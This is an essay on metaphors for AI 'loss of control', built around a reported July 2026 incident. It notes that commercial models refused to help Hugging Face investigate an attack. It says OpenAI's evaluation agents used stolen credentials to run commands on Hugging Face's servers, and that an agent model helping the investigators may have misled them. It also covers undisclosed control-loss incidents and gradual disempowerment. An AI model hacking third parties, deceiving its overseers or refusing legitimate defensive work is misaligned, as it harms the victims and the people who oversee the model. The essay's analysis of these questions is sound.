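| | Who is at the controls? | What sets the speed? | Can the direction change? | Can it be stopped safely? | Who is on board, and did they choose to be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broom** | The apprentice, then nobody | The spell | Nobody tries | Yes, with the right word | The apprentice, who chose; his master didn't |
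| **Pilotless plane** | Nobody | Engines and the need for lift | Only if someone takes over | Only by landing | Passengers, who chose; people on the ground didn't |
| **Car with no steering wheel** | A driver who can't steer | The accelerator | No | Yes, if there is room to brake | The driver, who chose, and the family |
| **Unstoppable train** | Nobody who can brake it | Its engine or a slope | Only at switches set in advance | No | Passengers, who expected it to stop |
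| **Race** | Each runner, but nobody controls the field | The other runners | Each runner can turn, but will lose | Yes, but one who stops alone loses | Runners, who chose; others share the risk |
| **Chain reaction** | An operator with control rods | Growth per round and time between rounds | No, it only grows or shrinks | Yes, if caught early, though heat remains | Operators, who chose; neighbours who may not know |
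| **July 2026** | OpenAI's staff | The agents' pace and how many OpenAI launched | Yes, through training and instructions | Yes | OpenAI, which chose; Hugging Face didn't |

None of the metaphors fully matches the last row. The broom and the chain reaction are closest to it on whether a safe stop was possible, and the pilotless plane and the unstoppable train are furthest from it.

### A runaway thing has no author

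Describing an AI system as running away makes it easy to forget that people started it. For example, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) appeared with the description "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Readers wouldn't guess from that line that staff had looked into the agents' behaviour in June and let the tests continue.

Literal language can also leave people out. OpenAI's technical report includes the sentence "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." Somebody at the company decided to resume them, but the sentence omits who decided and why.

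California's lawsuit brings human decisions back into the account. The state's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. A court can consider that argument only if someone describes the attack as the result of choices.

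Still, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so an account that mentions only managers would also leave out something important. The Social Europe article argues that such systems lack real agency because they can't set their own goals, so responsibility stays with the people who do. One of its tests for agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Some agents did refuse to join the attack, but they were refusing other agents, not OpenAI, and it isn't clear whether their reasons count as values. We can hold the company responsible without settling this, just as we hold a dangerous dog's owner responsible without deciding what the dog intended.

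### Sliding between a figure of speech and a technical claim

Many AI terms have both an everyday meaning and a narrower technical one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that people in the field benefit from this ambiguity. In everyday language, an agent is somebody who can form intentions and take responsibility. In AI, it can be a program that repeatedly generates text and uses software tools. A company can advertise its "agents", let customers imagine the everyday meaning, and fall back on the technical one if anyone objects. The paper calls this "glosslighting", and its argument requires only that the misunderstanding be foreseeable, even if nobody means to deceive.

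The paper is about other terms, but its argument also applies to metaphors for control. If a speaker says that AI is in a "chain reaction", it may sound as if someone has measured the reaction's multiplication factor. If a physicist then asks for the number, the speaker can reply that the phrase was only a figure of speech.

"Loss of control" is even more ambiguous. California's complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that it had made only 27 such incidents public. Russell uses the same words for a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". The July attack wouldn't count under the stricter definitions, because OpenAI regained control within days. Hinton told reporters in August about AI's growing "ability to escape control" but also said that "we're still in control". A headline has room for only one of these remarks,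 but he can consistently believe both if the first is about particular systems and the second about AI as a whole.

LaCroix and colleagues recommend plain technical language, and they doubt that scare quotes or footnotes are enough to correct a misleading term. Plain language wouldn't always be less frightening, though. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argues that the panic over the attack repeated the industry's stories about how powerful its products are. He objects to the words "cheating" and "hacking", and says that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted its agents properly. He is right about the restrictions, but "hacking" is the plain word for what the agents did, which was to use other people's credentials to run commands on another company's servers.

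### Losing control without a crash

All six images encourage people to watch for a dramatic event, such as a flood, a crash or an explosion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without one. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to listen to the public. This could happen even if each replacement is sensible and popular and no AI system disobeys anyone.

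Governments funded mainly by oil give some idea of how this might work, because they depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. The outcome isn't inevitable, since many democracies also have oil. The whole process could happen without a crash, so someone waiting for one could miss it.

The investigations of the July attack include a small example of this kind of dependence. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, but they thought they couldn't have done the investigation in that time without it.

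Hugging Face also used AI to analyse the attackers' actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker, so it used an open model on its own computers. In both cases, people needed AI to find out what AI had done, though nobody lost control of anything dramatic. Other companies' safeguards also determined which AI Hugging Face could use.

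### What a careful speaker should add

Defenders of these metaphors can reply that the public can't discuss an unfamiliar danger without comparing it to something. Few voters will read OpenAI's technical report, and even that report uses metaphors such as "sandbox" and "message board". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who criticized "fear-mongering" on a panel with Hinton, went on to call every tool a "double-edged sword". LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors can be useful in science. For example, researchers have learned how crowds move by comparing them to flowing water, while knowing where the comparison no longer holds.

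This is a good defence of using comparisons, but not of any particular one. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", but a warning shot is normally fired deliberately and aimed to miss, whereas nobody at OpenAI intended this attack and it hit Hugging Face.

A careful speaker can say whether the metaphor describes a particular AI system or the whole industry, who could have acted and what they decided, how much time they had, and where the comparison fails. Mollick (2026) asks a useful related question, "But whose agency?", in discussing the growing importance of agency in *Agency and Agents*.

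To describe the July attack, the speaker might compare OpenAI to an aircrew that heard an alarm in June, misjudged it and flew on for three more weeks. The speaker might add that OpenAI, unlike the aircrew, could have stopped at any moment without hurting anyone. Listeners may forget this difference, as LaCroix and colleagues would expect, but if they remember the aircrew, they will still know that people were at the controls.
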